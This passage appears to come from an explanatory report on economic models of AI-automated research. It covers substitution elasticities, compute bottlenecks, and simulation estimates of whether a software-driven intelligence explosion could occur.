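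The formula also assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A lab could partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, for example by checking an idea with extra computer simulations when its senior researchers are busy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if more of one input can't make up for less of another, and higher the more easily it can. When AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, Tadepalli's model gives a maximum speed-up of

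(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 80% of the tasks, this maximum is 5 when σ is 0 but about 62 when σ is 0.61. The 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation, not data on AI labs, so the true maximum could be almost anywhere between 5 and 62.

Tadepalli concludes that a software explosion requires efficiency to grow fast enough to supply more AI labour, and AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to use that labour. The returns ratio for each must be above 1. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for taking over tasks, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

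Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

Bottlenecks can also make acceleration fade after a short burst. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that improves only one of two parts of training. If the parts cost the same and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress on software and mathematics could accelerate while other abilities lag behind.

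### Can thinking replace experimental compute?

Tadepalli's simulations leave out one potential bottleneck, the compute that AI researchers need for their experiments. An AI company could run a million brilliant researchers and still make little progress if they all had to wait for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They again use σ, this time for substitution between the two. The effect of σ is large. If labour and compute have equal weight and a lab gets 100 times as much labour with the same compute, its research effort rises by these factors:

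| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

If σ is above 1, research effort can grow without limit as labour does, and acceleration requires only that λ exceed β, as in the basic model. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute limits research effort. An explosion would then require β to be below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

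They estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will use much more compute per employee. Their 27 observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from these data depending on what they counted. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. They then counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a discovery on a small model may not carry over to a large one. This gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

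The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we go by the falling price of compute, they may have been using it to replace something else, but if we go by the rising price of large experiments, they probably couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant. The higher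 estimate also fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It also raises a related concern about training compute. Gundlach and colleagues had found that many efficiency gains appear mainly in large models, so in an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until companies could afford larger training runs. But researchers may have found so many methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work at a fixed size.

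Forethought argues that automated researchers could get around a shortage of compute by learning more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if the models that researchers need to study grow just as fast.

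Whitfill and Wu include learning from small experiments in their model as a fixed multiplier. If researchers can draw conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier does not affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs. But if each generation of AI could learn from smaller experiments than the last, the same chips would support more and more useful experiments. Greater intelligence could then raise the limit that chips place on progress, which extra copies of the same system could not do. TasteVal provides some evidence that newer models can learn from smaller experiments, since they need less compute to reach the same result, but all its experiments run on a single chip. Nobody has shown that the saving carries over to the largest models.

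Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could directly measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other by giving research teams random amounts of each. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
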